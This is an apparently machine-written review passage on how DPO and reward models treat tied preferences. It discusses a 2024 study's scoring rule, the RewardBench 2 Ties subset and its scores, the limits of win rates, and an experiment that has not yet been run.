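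### What the 2024 study says about ties

The paper provides very little evidence on whether trained models reproduce ties, although it includes a rule for scoring them. On AlpacaFarm, an even split of votes counts as a tie, and the model is right if the probabilities it gives the two responses differ by less than 0.01. Whole responses nearly always have probabilities far below 0.01, so almost every tie would count as correct and adding ties would raise the accuracies, but the published accuracies fell. Without the length correction, all 14 dropped to about 86 or 87 percent of their previous values, which is what would happen if roughly one pair in seven were a tie and the software marked every tie wrong. The software may have applied the tolerance to log-probabilities. The length-corrected results with ties are also inconsistent, with Gemma-7B-IT scoring 15.8 percent in one table and 41 percent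 in another.

The rule would be doubtful even if the software applied it correctly. An ideal DPO policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of tied responses, so a policy that had learned the tie perfectly would fail the test. DPO's scores are better for detecting ties.

### What later work confirmed or changed

Later papers have mostly accepted the finding. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists difficulty correcting wrong orders as a known limitation of DPO. *FocalPO* (2025) treats this difficulty as a reason to focus training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Haldar and colleagues' small gains in agreement with a reward model's ranking are also consistent with the finding. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 measurements on current large models.

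Two theoretical papers give other reasons why DPO can get an order wrong. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) considers pairs where the reference policy favors the loser so strongly that the best policy under RLHF, the older two-stage method, would favor it too. DPO's loss on a recorded pair keeps falling as the policy moves towards the winner, so the two methods have different target policies. Most datasets record one vote per pair, so DPO pushes the policy towards the winner without limit, whether the choice was a near-tie or unanimous.

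*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a policy is too simple to fit all the comparisons, the number of comparisons of each pair can change which response DPO favors. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each of the other two pairs, the best response gets 0.21, the lowest. A complete ranking of three responses contributes one comparison of each pair, but dropping ties or keeping only the best and worst responses makes the counts unequal. Real language models have far more parameters, so the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

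Zhang and Ranganath, who both worked on the 2024 study, raise a more basic objection in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They argue that ranking accuracy is the wrong thing to measure because it counts pairs of responses that the model may hardly ever write. They say an evaluation should respect people's preferences and weight each response by how often the model produces it, and they prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions.

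That is a good argument about which model to deploy, but it doesn't settle whether the model has learned the ranking. Their setup has only wins and losses, and a win rate doesn't measure how a policy treats equally good responses. If B and C do equally well against every opponent, a policy that always writes B has the same win rate as one that writes each half the time.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

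The closest thing to a standard test of ties is part of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. With some help from AI models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, and checked the answers by hand. One prompt, which asks for a color of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

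The result combines two criteria. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose red, green and violet are correct, brown is wrong, and a model scores them 5.0, 4.6, 4.1 and 2.0. The correct answers span 0.9 points and the lowest is 2.1 above brown, so the model meets both criteria. If green instead gets 3.5 and violet 2.2, the order is still right, but red is 2.8 above violet and violet is only 0.2 above brown, so the model fails the second criterion.

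LMUnit, a judge model built on Llama 3.1 70B, has the highest Ties score among the leading models listed in the paper, at 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best average over the whole benchmark, scored 81.2 on Ties. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. Differences of a few points mean little because Ties has 102 prompts.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, all with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. For each combination of starting model and training data, the table gives the Ties results of the model with the highest average score over the whole benchmark.

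| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, trained on both datasets, scored 88.3. So a model can do well on this test after training only on winners and losers, presumably because the starting model could already identify the colors of the rainbow. With the same loss, changing the data moved the Qwen model's score by up to 32 points. An experiment meant to show that a new loss improves the treatment of ties would therefore have to hold the starting model and the data fixed.

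Small models do much worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports results for reward models trained in the standard way and for DPO's own scores used as rewards. For Qwen3-0.6B, the standard model scored 5.5 on ties and DPO scored 7.9. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 6.1 and 12.5. DPO's advantage on the whole benchmark was larger, at 13 points for both sizes, so most of its gain had little to do with ties.

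Other recent papers that use the benchmark have changed the Ties test or left it out. *VERA* (2026), which studies models as judges, has them select answers instead of comparing score margins, and states that its Ties results are not comparable with the published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the Ties subset because it does not fit the paper's evaluation method.

The test also covers only one kind of tie. Its answers are short and either right or wrong, with no middle level like B and C. The researchers, rather than a panel of judges, decided which answers are equal. The test measures scores, not the responses a policy writes.

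### Why win rates cannot settle the question

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with reinforcement learning, and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine standard tests. One reward model scored 31 on Ties, and its policy averaged 60.2. Another scored 63 on Ties, and its policy averaged 59.8. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training. Both reward models improved the policy, but the averages did not show that one handled ties much better than the other. These tests measured accuracy, and win rates judged by an AI model have further problems.

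The choice of judge can affect the measured preferences. In a test with 977 prompts, the reward models tended to prefer text from the language model they were built on, and earlier research had found a similar preference in AI judges. When Malik and colleagues asked AI judges for ratings from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several responses the same rating, so these ratings are too coarse to check fine distinctions. Response length can also affect the measured preferences, as Tang and Feng's adjusted results showed.

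The training data often differs too, because a listwise method may learn from more responses per prompt than the DPO baseline. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses. A loss that learns from several good responses therefore has an advantage over one that learns from a single good response, even if its formula is no better.

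Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. With the same starting model, data and loss, changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data raised the Ties score of one of Malik and colleagues' reward models from 31 to 58.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would start by having several people rank the same four to six responses to each prompt, with separate buttons for "equally good", "can't tell" and "can't compare". The dataset would record who made each ranking, and the researchers would set aside some prompts, with all their rankings, for testing.

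They would then train the same starting model on the same responses with each loss: DPO on the clear pairs, DPO-D on all pairs, Plackett–Luce with random tie-breaks, the marginal likelihood and Davidson–Luce. Neither DPO on clear pairs nor the marginal likelihood treats a tie as evidence of equality, so comparing them would show the effect of joint modelling. Davidson–Luce does treat ties as evidence of equality, and comparing it with the marginal likelihood would show whether this helps. Every loss would get the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds.

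The main test would compare the models' predictions with held-out human rankings, using all four measures from the start of this section. DPO has no tie parameter, so the researchers would fit one for every model on a separate set of rankings before comparing the predicted probabilities. They would also measure how well one judge's ranking predicts another's, since a model can't be expected to match people much more closely than people match each other. Length-controlled human win rates would show whether better scores lead to better writing.

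The test set would have to be large. If two trained models disagree on 15 percent of clear pairs, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy with 90 percent reliability takes about 3,900 independent pairs. Rankings like the one in the example have five clear pairs each, so the test would need at least 800 rankings, and more in practice because pairs from one ranking are correlated.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though existing studies contain parts of it. Yamashita and colleagues trained models with three losses on the same kind of comparisons, but the comparisons came from automatic checkers. Guo and colleagues used ties that people declared, but only between two responses, and tested on pairs with a clear winner. The tests of DPO-RK and DPO-D included held-out ties, but these were defined by an automatic translation metric.

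LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* could provide some of the test data. It has 16,038 pairs with human preferences, and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all labeled for correctness. A researcher could use the second part to measure how much scores vary among many correct answers to one prompt, but this would not show whether people consider those answers equally good.
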